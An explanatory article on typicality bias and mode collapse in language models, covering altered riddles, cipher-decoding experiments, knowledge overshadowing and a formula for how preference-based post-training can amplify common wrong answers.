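# When generative models give the common answer instead of the right one: typicality bias, mode collapse and how to tell them from a lack of ability

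## What it means to give the common answer instead of the right one

Generative models are programs that produce text, code or pictures after learning from very large collections of examples. They tend to produce what was common in those examples, sometimes even when the input calls for something else. One of the simplest cases is an altered riddle, which a model may answer as if it were the original.

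In a well-known riddle, a cowboy comes into town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes one word, so that the cowboy leaves on Monday. This needs no trick, since Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still answers "Friday is the horse" has answered the original riddle instead of the one it was given.

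That is a typicality error, a wrong answer that would be right for a more common input resembling the one given. The familiar original is that more common input, here the old riddle. The same error occurs in code when a programmer asks for a function that adds two numbers and squares the result, and the model writes one that squares each number and then adds them, which is what people more often want. Such errors come from typicality bias, a model's tendency to favor, more than the input warrants, outputs that were common in training.

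The last clause of that definition matters because leaning on the common reading is often correct, for instance when a question is garbled or cut short. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that most questions shaped like riddles do contain a trick, so a model that expects one is making a sound statistical guess. They reply that, whatever one calls the behaviour, the models do not check whether this question has a trick. Expecting a trick seems reasonable only until the model has read the whole riddle. The effect is also large. Nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered ones, all without thinking mode, a setting in which a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers.

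### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_b e^{s_b}}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $s_a$ is the score of token $a$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

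Models usually pick each token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose that the first word of the reply settles which answer follows, and that the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the first word of the horse answer and 0.3 to that of the calendar answer. With the same model, greedy decoding then produces the horse answer every time, and sampling produces it about seven times in ten. A person who has seen only one reply cannot tell whether the horse answer had a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. Fascendini and colleagues sampled ten replies to each riddle. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used greedy decoding for their experiments on code, which shows the top choice but doesn't show how close the runner-up was.

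The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. They adjust its parameters to lower the average of $-\log q(a \mid h)$ over the tokens that came next in the data, a term that is large when the model gave the real next token a low probability. A riddle that appears on thousands of web pages enters that average thousands of times, while an altered version that someone wrote last month does not enter it.

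Post-training is the later training on instructions, human preferences or checkable tasks. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) describes how OpenAI used the first two to train InstructGPT, an early assistant model. For instruction tuning, OpenAI trained the model on example exchanges showing the preferred kind of reply. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, it then trained a second model to pick the better of two outputs and used those choices to reward the original model. Training on checkable tasks replaces the second model with a test, such as whether a program runs correctly.

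The prior of an answer is the probability the model gives it before taking the details of the input into account. A prior can win when it shouldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horse answer starts out 50 times as probable as the calendar answer. The word "Monday" ought to overturn that completely, but if the model's learned response to the word favours the calendar answer by a factor of only 20, the horse answer stays ahead by 50 to 20, or about 0.7 to 0.3. This calculation describes the model's behaviour from the outside and does not imply that the network stores a prior and a correction in separate places.

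The term "typicality bias" has related meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use it for a bias in preference data, where human raters tend to favour familiar text among equally correct answers. This human bias is one possible cause of the bias in models. *Stranger Things* (2026) applies the term to vision models that recognise objects less well in unusual surroundings, with gaps of 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points across five model families. Those models label pictures rather than write text, so the pull toward the usual evidently isn't limited to text generation.

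### Two problems that share the name mode collapse

People also call the horse answer "mode collapse", which causes confusion. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators in which one network turns random numbers into pictures while a second tries to tell those pictures from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) warned of a "Helvetica scenario", in which the first network turns many different random inputs into the same picture. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls this mode collapse and notes that complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, in which many pictures share the same colours and textures or show the same dog, is common.

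Hamilton extended the term to language models after collecting 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The newest of the three, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly named its characters Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever kind of author the prompt asked for.

In this sense mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers when many would be valid. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make it measurable. They take the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt coincide:

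$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

The inverse, $1/C$, is the effective number of answers in use. Six equally likely answers give $C = 1/6$ and an effective number of six. If one answer takes 70% and the other five take 6% each, $C$ rises to about 0.51 and the effective number falls to about two. The ratio $R$ is the model's $C$ divided by that of the population it should resemble. Mode collapse means that $R$ is above 1, but $R$ can also be below 1. Skobelev and colleagues compared four models with human solutions to programming problems, using a version of $C$ that counts similarity instead of exact matches. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did.

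Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested four models on logic puzzles, where there is no dispute about which answers are valid. Each puzzle had two, four or six correct solutions, and the models were asked for any one of them, 32 times per puzzle. On the six-solution puzzles, the most frequent solution made up 58–72% of the valid replies. If each solution had been equally likely, the most frequent one would have made up about 26%.

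All those replies were correct, and the most frequent one wasn't obviously a familiar answer, since the puzzles assigned abstract entities to abstract values. The best predictor of that answer was a search procedure that starts with the entity that has the fewest options left, tries its values in the order the prompt lists them, and reports the first complete solution. So a narrow spread of answers doesn't by itself show a bias toward what was common in training.

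On the altered riddle, by contrast, a good model *should* concentrate on one answer. A model that gives the correct calendar answer a hundred times out of a hundred has $C = 1$, but so does a model that gives the wrong horse answer every time. No measure of variety can distinguish these models, so an answer key is needed. Increasing variety is also a poor fix, since at best it makes a model that is always wrong sometimes right. It is clearer to use "mode collapse" for the lack of variety and "typicality error" for the wrong answer.

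The two may still have a common cause. *PRISM* (2026) describes post-trained models as concentrating on a small set of familiar kinds of output. A tendency toward the familiar would produce both dull stories in open-ended tasks and wrong answers to questions that have one correct answer. This is a hypothesis to test case by case, and the logic puzzles are a reason not to assume it.

### The human parallel and where it stops

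People have a related weakness, which *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) named the "availability heuristic". They judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged first place likelier for most of the letters, presumably because words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "acknowledge" or "joke".

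People can go wrong by relying on what comes easily to mind. Jones and Steinhardt hypothesized that a code model might similarly go wrong by writing the solution to a related problem that appeared more often in its training data. Their experiments supported this hypothesis for Codex, an early OpenAI code model. They use humans only as a "reference system", a source of hypotheses, and don't claim to fully understand the mechanism inside the model.

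That caution is right, and the parallel is looser than it first looks. The people in the letter study got a frequency wrong because they relied on ease of recall, which didn't match the facts. A model that gives the horse answer may have the frequency right, since that answer usually does follow that sort of question. Its mistake is to apply the frequency to a case that the wording excludes. Tversky and Kahneman distinguish the old law of memory, that repetition strengthens an association, from the heuristic, which infers frequency from the strength of the association. The model's error resembles the law more than the heuristic.

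A model making a typicality error gives the prior too much weight, but people can also give it too little. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some had learned that the group was 70% engineers, others that it was 30%. Both groups gave essentially the same judgments. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, they said 50%, whatever the proportion. When Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to people as well, people did worse on the genuine ones, often by taking them literally, and models did worse on the altered ones, usually by answering as if there were a trick. Human biases can therefore be used to support either prediction about models, and only experiments on the models can settle which one holds.

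### Three explanations for a wrong answer

We can't tell from the horse answer alone why the model gave it. Typicality bias is one explanation. If it is the right one, the model can work out that three days after Friday is Monday but gave the old riddle's answer anyway.

The second explanation is a capability limit, meaning that the model cannot do the task under any reasonable prompt. This is unlikely when a current model fails to count three days ahead, but it may well be true when the task is an intricate program or a crowded picture, and the output's resemblance to a common answer may be a coincidence. Failure to produce an answer is weak evidence that a model can't produce it. When Hou and Tang added clues that left only one solution, their models' average success rate on the abstract puzzles was 95–100%, even for solutions they rarely produced without the clues. The clues also made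 the puzzles easier, so this result shows that the models could reach those solutions with help, but not that they had considered them before.

The third explanation is that the question was ambiguous and the answer is defensible. In the altered cowboy riddle, the man leaves on Monday, so the trick is unnecessary, but he could still be riding a horse named Friday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the plain answer to each altered riddle. After reading the replies, they found that some of the trick answers were logically valid and used a more lenient key for their main results. In the cowboy pair they tested, the rider arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and the lenient key accepts a horse named Sunday. Other alterations rule out the original answer. Fire lives when fed and dies when given water, but if the riddle is changed to describe something that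 *thrives* on water, "fire" is wrong on any reading.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. If a model understands a task poorly, a strong prior sways it more easily, so a small bias does more damage. The remedies still differ. An ambiguous question needs rewriting, and a capability limit needs a better model or a tool. A prompt that draws attention to the unusual detail is unlikely to help much unless the cause is typicality bias.

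The first step is to predict the error before seeing the model's answer, by naming the familiar original and writing down the answer it would produce. Almost any wrong answer can be made to fit some more common question, so a match noticed afterwards proves little. The second step is to check whether the model's mistakes are that particular answer or a scatter of unrelated ones. Jones and Steinhardt worked this way, looking first for a drop in accuracy and then for the specific wrong program they had expected. The third step is to test the cause, for example by rewording the problem so that it resembles nothing famous. The last is to reduce the error and check that the model still gets the unaltered version right, since a prompt that makes a model treat every riddle as altered will also make it miss the original answer, that the horse is named Friday.

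## Predicting errors from pretraining: how common the task and the answer are

We can predict many typicality errors from how base models are trained. Learning only what usually comes next greatly lowers the training loss, the average of $-\log q$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 cowboy riddles in the data have the horse answer, and that in the remaining one the man leaves on a different day and the calendar answer is right. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. A model that ignores the day and always gives the horse answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.056. Reading the day perfectly would lower the loss from 0.056 to zero, which is less than a tenth of the drop from 0.69 to 0.056. If the exception makes up only one riddle in a thousand, a model that has learned how common each answer is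 can lower its loss by only about 0.008 by reading the day.

Training a model to predict text therefore rewards a strong prior and gives little reward for reading a detail that rarely changes the answer. The model may still learn to read the detail, because days of the week matter in many other texts, but this training doesn't guarantee that it will do so reliably enough to outweigh the prior.

### How the prior and the input combine

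Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells us how reliable is reliable enough. For a prompt $x$ and a possible answer $a$,

$$P(a \mid x) \propto P(x \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the prior, and $P(x \mid a)$ is the probability of seeing this prompt if $a$ is the answer. The second quantity is where the details of the input come in, so we can call it the model's reading of the input. To compare the familiar answer $f$ with the right answer $r$, divide one by the other:

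$$\frac{P(f \mid x)}{P(r \mid x)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(r)} \times \frac{P(x \mid f)}{P(x \mid r)}$$

If the prior favours the familiar answer 1000 to 1 and the reading favours the right one 100 to 1, the combined odds are 1000 × 1/100, so the familiar answer still wins 10 to 1. The reading isn't poor, since against a prior of 10 to 1 it would put the right answer ahead 10 to 1.

Errors should appear where the model extracts little information from the input or where its prior strongly favors a wrong answer. A model can interpret two questions equally well and still get only one right, because the correct answer to the other is much less common.

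A prior can matter even in a task with exactly one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher. If the model estimated $P(x \mid a)$ perfectly, the prior would have no effect, because $P(x \mid a)$ would be zero for every wrong answer, and zero times any prior is zero. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model's estimates are unlikely to be that exact. With inexact estimates, several candidates keep some probability, and the prior helps to decide among them.

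The journal version of the same paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), adds a reason why a reading might be weak. A model that has seen few examples of a task has had little chance to learn how its inputs relate to its answers, so its reading is noisier and the prior has more influence. A rare input can have the same effect, though less reliably, since neural networks often handle new inputs well when they resemble old ones. Before trusting an answer, it therefore helps to check how common the task, the correct answer and the input each are.

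### The experiments behind *Embers of Autoregression*

Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" in the title *Embers of Autoregression* are the traces that this training leaves in a model's other work. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues looked for these traces in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, using eleven tasks that included decoding ciphers, reversing lists of words, forming acronyms and counting. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words. The tasks also had to be hard enough to cause some errors, because a model that gets everything right shows no pattern. Most prompts asked only for the answer, not the working.

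The researchers varied how probable the correct answer was by using three sets of sentences as answers. The first set was 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set. In the cipher task, for example, each letter of the sentence is moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the model has to move it back.

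GPT-4's accuracy fell in nearly every comparison when the task, the answer or the input was less common:

| What varied | Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentences) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentences) | 53% (shuffled words) |
| Answer | Forming an acronym | 76% (common words) | 67% (rare words) |
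| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Task | Applying a formula to a number | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (a similar formula) |
| Task | Sorting words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% (ordinary sentences) | 11% (shuffled words) |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% (often mentioned) | 23% (seldom mentioned) |

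Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants treat words that begin with a consonant identically and differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, so the drop from 42% to 23% is rather striking.

The shift ciphers are the clearest evidence that how common a task is matters more than how difficult it is. People use a shift of 13 on internet forums to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence that began "Well, it was not exactly planned" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Across all 25 shifts, it scored at least 50% on the three most common (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% on every other. It scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a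 shift of 2, which the number of steps can't explain.

GPT-4 gave the right answer a third of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. The result held when the researchers chose inputs so that both formulas had the same correct answers, so how common the answers are can't explain the difference.

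Sorting needed another check, because reverse order might simply be harder. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

In counting, the task stays the same while the answer changes. GPT-4 answered 30 when given a list of 30 letters, but it also answered 30 when given a list of 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29. Longer lists are harder to count, so McCoy and colleagues also compared numbers that are at least twice as common as the numbers just above and below them with those neighbours. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers, although the average list length was the same.

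How common the input was usually made little difference. The large exception was birthdays, where a model can't work out the date from the name and must have learned it in training.

The journal version extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and the probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect in all but two comparisons. One exception was Gemini's cipher decoding, which was wrong every time.

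### What the models wrote instead

McCoy and colleagues designed one experiment to predict the wrong answers as well as the drop in accuracy. They replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar word that was grammatical but odd, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", then encoded the sentence by shifting each letter 13 places. In this cipher "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy", so the encoded words differ only in the last letter. GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". It also changed a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". Both models produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one.

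This is close to a pure typicality error. The model reads nearly all of the input correctly, and the one wrong word in its output is the word its prior would predict. McCoy and colleagues note that people would probably make some of the same substitutions, and that correcting an apparent typo is often helpful. The correction is an error here only because the instruction was to decode the text as written.

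With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, the answers were much further from the correct text. Several were famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, which the model gave for a sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper. The Bayesian account predicts both patterns. If the model decodes the text well except at one point, its answer will be close to the right one. If it decodes the text very poorly, it has little besides the prior to use, so it gives whatever is common in general.

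Some errors replace a common word with a rarer one. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher with a shift of 2, it wrote "decryption" instead of the more common "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, and that vocabulary influenced the answer. Predicting an error therefore means considering what the prompt's wording makes likely, as well as what is common in text at large.

Asking the model to work letter by letter helps but does not remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 write out each decoded letter before the whole word. The words all had seven letters and ranged from ordinary ones like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw". Accuracy varied from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the correct word was.

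Because GPT-4 wrote out the decoded letters, the researchers could check whether its final answer matched them. With a shift of 4 and 100 nonsense words, GPT-4 decoded all the letters correctly 21 times but then gave the wrong word in 14 of those cases. With 100 common words, it decoded all the letters correctly 26 times and gave the wrong word in only 7. The prior also helped GPT-4 recover from mistakes. It got letters wrong in 74 of the common words but still gave the correct final answer for 34 of them, compared with 1 of 79 for the nonsense words.

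I put more weight on the 14 spoiled answers than on any accuracy score, because the model had already produced the right letters and then didn't use them.

### Reasoning models and later tests

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether training for reasoning would remove the effect. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports o1's results on a selection of the earlier tasks. The model did far better than its predecessors overall, but it still did worse when the right answer was improbable. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens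 on improbable answers in all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability.

On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare task in each pair. A gap appeared only when McCoy and colleagues made the tests harder. In one harder test, all the words to be sorted began with the letter i, and o1 was better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. With ciphers, it did about as well on the rare shift of 12 as on the common shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but worse when the answer was improbable. We should expect this if the rare shift makes decoding a little noisier, because the noise would do no harm when the prior favours the right answer but would cause errors when the prior favours a wrong one.

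Two tasks can take a model different amounts of work even when its accuracy on them is nearly equal. For example, o1 formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

Later tests are less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating better task instructions and tests it on shift ciphers with models that include o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The generated instructions helped most on uncommon shifts and also improved the weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting. They may have helped because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the errors on rare shifts came partly from a missing step in the procedure rather than a preference for common answers.

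Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured a prior directly. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. Since a random string hides no message, every shift is equally plausible, and any preference must come from the model. For string $i$ and shift $k$, they write

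$$y_{i,k} = u_k + \delta_{i,k} + \text{noise}$$

where $y_{i,k}$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives shift $k$ against a reference shift, $u_k$ is the prior's contribution and $\delta_{i,k}$ is the contribution of the input. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule with logarithms taken, so that multiplication becomes addition. For random strings $\delta$ is zero, and the estimate of $u_k$ is close to a plain average of the observed log odds.

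None of the models treated the shifts equally. Google's two Gemma 3 models favoured a few shifts, mostly small ones, and the larger model put most of its probability around a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and favoured larger shifts. Counts from web text are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to a model's prior, which can differ between models. The experiment also contains no typicality errors, because a random string has no right answer for the prior to displace. The models are small, so the results don't show how strong the prior is in the leading systems of late 2026.

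### Setting the frequencies in training

Most of this evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate what was common from public collections of web text. Common things also differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency, and those differences could explain some of the errors. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by training models on artificial data whose frequencies they set themselves.

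Their data contained pairs of statements that shared most of their tokens but differed in a distinguishing part and in the answer. One kind of statement appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then prompted the model with the rarer statement and checked whether it gave the answer that belonged to the common one. They divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model gave that answer correctly to the common prompt, so that a model which had simply failed to learn the common answer would not seem free of errors. This relative error rate $R$ followed

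$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where $P$ is the ratio of the two frequencies and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each time the common statement became ten times as frequent relative to the rare one, the error rate rose by the same amount.

The experimenters also varied how much of the prompt distinguished the two statements. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", by their count only one token out of seven, "singer", rules out the country's leader, and one model answered "Kim Jong Un". The error rate again rose logarithmically as the distinguishing part became a smaller share of the prompt. So creating either of the conditions that matter under Bayes' rule, an extreme prior or a weak reading of the prompt, produced more errors.

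Larger models made more of these errors, which is less expected. Zhang and colleagues think that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so lose rare distinctions. I'd hesitate to apply this to current systems, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters and the artificial statements were made of randomly chosen tokens, with no meaning to help a model keep them apart. In *Embers of Autoregression*, the larger GPT-4 was usually more accurate than GPT-3.5, though its accuracy depended on probability in the same way.

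### A rare task or an improbable answer

Anyone trying to explain a wrong answer needs to know whether the task was rare or only the answer was, because a model may never have learned the skill a rare task requires. GPT-4's scores on a shift of 12 are consistent with a model that can decode the message but tends to output a more likely sentence instead. They are equally consistent with a model that has learned which letters correspond under a shift of 13 but never learned to count through the alphabet. The sentence about the apocalypse doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that can't decode any of the message will still produce something fluent and ordinary.

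Questions of fact raise the same difficulty. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and five other models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured how well known a person or city was by its number of Wikipedia pages in different languages. Roughly 40–70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the subject, were better known than the correct one. The tendency was strongest for birthplaces, where accuracy was lowest. The median wrong city had 186 pages, compared with 75 for the right one, and the same cities came up repeatedly. For films, the median wrong director had 5 pages and the right one 21. So a model may give a famous wrong answer when it has no idea of the right one, and the answer's fame is no evidence that the model knew better.

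The popularity of a question's subject can help explain why a model answered wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts the errors of a Llama 3 model into those driven by an association with the subject and those without one. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were errors without such an association and 1% were errors driven by one. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. A wrong answer about an obscure person is therefore most likely due to missing knowledge. For a famous person, a misleading association is a serious possibility, though still the less common kind of error.

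Low accuracy on improbable answers to a single task is better evidence of bias. GPT-4's accuracy on a shift of 13 fell from 51% to 13% when the answers were improbable, although the procedure and the instructions stayed the same. GPT-4 could often carry out the procedure, so a missing skill would not explain why it succeeded with one sentence and failed with another.

The gap shows that the prior affects the answer, but it doesn't prove that the skill is intact. A strong prior raises the score on ordinary sentences as well as lowering it on strange ones, so some of GPT-4's 51% may be good guessing on top of partial decoding, as the 34 rescued words suggest. Testing whether the model can decode without help from the prior requires a competence control, such as the version of the cipher that uses numbers instead of letters, which GPT-4 solved almost perfectly.

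It helps to keep the task fixed and change only how common the correct answer is. If a model fails on common and unusual answers alike, a missing skill is the first thing to suspect. If it fails mainly on the unusual ones, and its wrong answers are similar to the right ones but more probable, typicality bias is the better explanation. The o1 results show why the effects of task and answer frequency need separate tests. The model did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still depended heavily on how common the answer was.

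GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 had also gone through post-training, which McCoy and colleagues set aside because next-word prediction takes up far more of the training. Later training on human preferences can sharpen a bias toward common answers, so it's unclear from their results how much of the bias came from that training and how much was already present in the base models.

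## Predicting errors from post-training: how a preference for familiar text strengthens common answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training amplifies raters' mild preference for familiar text, making the model much more likely to give answers that were already probable under the base model. They trace the preference to well-known psychological effects, such as people's tendency to like things they have seen before and to believe text that is easy to read. They also give a formula for working out when post-training should remove a common wrong answer and when it should strengthen it.

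### From a rater's preference to a model's probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each answer a score that reflects what raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues divide the score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the answer's true utility, or how good it is for the task, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives it, which is a reasonable measure of how typical the answer is. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias in preference data. If $\alpha$ is zero, familiarity doesn't affect the score. If it is positive, an answer ten times as probable as another of equal utility scores $2.3\alpha$ higher. The full equation also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

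Developers then train the model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Without the penalty, the model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. For a model with probabilities $\pi$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

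This problem has an exact solution. Let $G$ be the distribution proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$. The expression above equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $G$, so it is largest when $\pi$ and $G$ are the same. Substituting the two-part reward and collecting the powers of $\pi_0$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

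When two answers have equal utility, the exponential factor cancels, and only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. For example, the base model might give two equally good jokes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and the odds in favor of the first joke rise from 1.5:1 to about 15:1. The post-trained model then produces that joke 94% of the time.

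If $\alpha$ is zero, $\gamma$ is 1 and the jokes keep their original odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any two answers with equal rewards. Training keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model, so a rare good answer stays rare relative to an equally good common one, however small the penalty.

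### Measuring the preference

To check whether $\alpha$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also the one people had rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

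A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied by 1.42 to 1.47 the odds that an answer was the more helpful one. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, including those in which one answer was more correct than the other, with correctness as a separate variable. The estimates for typicality fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

The result is good evidence that raters' judgments correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence that typicality causes those judgments. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful. Some of the measured $\alpha$ could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

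A second test covered four preference datasets and five smaller base models. The base models assigned higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is weaker support because the test did not match the answers for correctness, and a base model may assign higher probability to correct answers. Also, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences in one dataset.

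### When the familiar answer is wrong

Zhang and colleagues apply their formula to answers that are tied on utility. The extension to wrong answers that follows is this reference's own. Suppose that the base model gives a wrong answer $R$ times the probability of the right one, and that the right answer is better by a utility gap $\Delta$. Dividing the formula for the wrong answer by the formula for the right one gives the odds after training:

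$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{wrong})}{\pi^*(\text{right})} = R^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ shows that the wrong answer wins when

$$(\alpha + \beta)\log R > \Delta$$

For illustration, let $R = 20$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$. The base model favours the wrong answer by 20 to 1, and the outcome after training depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Odds after training |
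|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,100 to 1 for the right answer |
| 0.2 | about 2.8 to 1 for the right answer |
| 0.3 | about 7 to 1 for the wrong answer |
| 0.57 | about 24,000 to 1 for the wrong answer |

At $\alpha = 0.3$, training has lowered the odds of the error, which were 20 to 1 before, but the error is still more likely than the right answer. When $\alpha \log R$ exceeds $\Delta$, which happens here when $\alpha$ is above 0.33, post-training makes the error more common than it was in the base model.

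With the same $\beta$ and $\Delta$ but no typicality bias in the preference data, the wrong answer would have to be more than 22,000 times as probable as the right one in the base model to remain more probable after post-training. With $\alpha = 0.57$, about 4.5 times is enough.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the measured $\alpha$ depends on how likelihoods and rewards are scaled. The HelpSteer estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are equal for a one-token answer, but if both answers are ten tokens long, a likelihood ratio of 20 between them is a difference of only 0.3 in log-probability per token. The left side of the inequality then falls from 2.0 to about 0.47, and the right answer wins. In the preference model behind the HelpSteer estimate, a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose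 the better answer about 73% of the time, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Only the direction of each effect carries over to real systems. A common wrong answer is more likely to survive when the base model strongly favours it, when raters reward familiarity, and when they score the right answer only slightly higher. In practice, the scores depend on what raters notice. A rater who skims the altered cowboy riddle and misses the word "Monday" may score the horse answer as highly as the calendar answer, or higher.

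### Other ways to lose variety

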